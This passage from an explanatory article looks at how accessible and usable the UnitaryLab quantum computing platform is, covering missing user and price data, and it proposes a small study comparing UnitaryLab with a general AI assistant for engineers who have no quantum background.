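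Youshu doesn't appear to have published a user count for UnitaryLab, though other Chinese platforms have published theirs. Jin Yirong, who pushed for the Beijing academy's Quafu cloud service, says it has more than 5,000 registered users and has completed nine million tasks since 2023. That is about 1,800 tasks per user, which suggests that programs submit a good share of the jobs automatically. Jin contrasts the nine million with more than a trillion for IBM in 2025 alone, but the two figures may not count the same thing. Even a reliable count would not show how many users had no quantum training or how many got a correct answer.

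Prices are also hard to find. UnitarySpark is meant for customers with a budget of about 100,000 yuan, but that isn't a list price. Such a budget would suit a laboratory or a company department but not most individuals. The public test of version 2.5 should have made access easier, but 投资界 gives neither its terms nor the number of people who joined. Programmers can download version 0.1.0 of UnitaryLab's separate development kit, which runs only on Python 3.11.

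There doesn't seem to be an independent review of UnitaryLab 2.0 or a study of non-specialists using it. A small study would be cheap. Researchers could recruit 100 engineers with no quantum background, give half of them UnitaryLab and the other half a general AI assistant with ordinary numerical software, and set everyone the same problems in heat flow and vibration. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other solved a given problem, the margin of error on that 30-point difference would be about 18 points, small enough to show which tool worked better. The researchers should also ask how confident people were in their answers, because trusting a wrong answer is worse than knowing the program failed.
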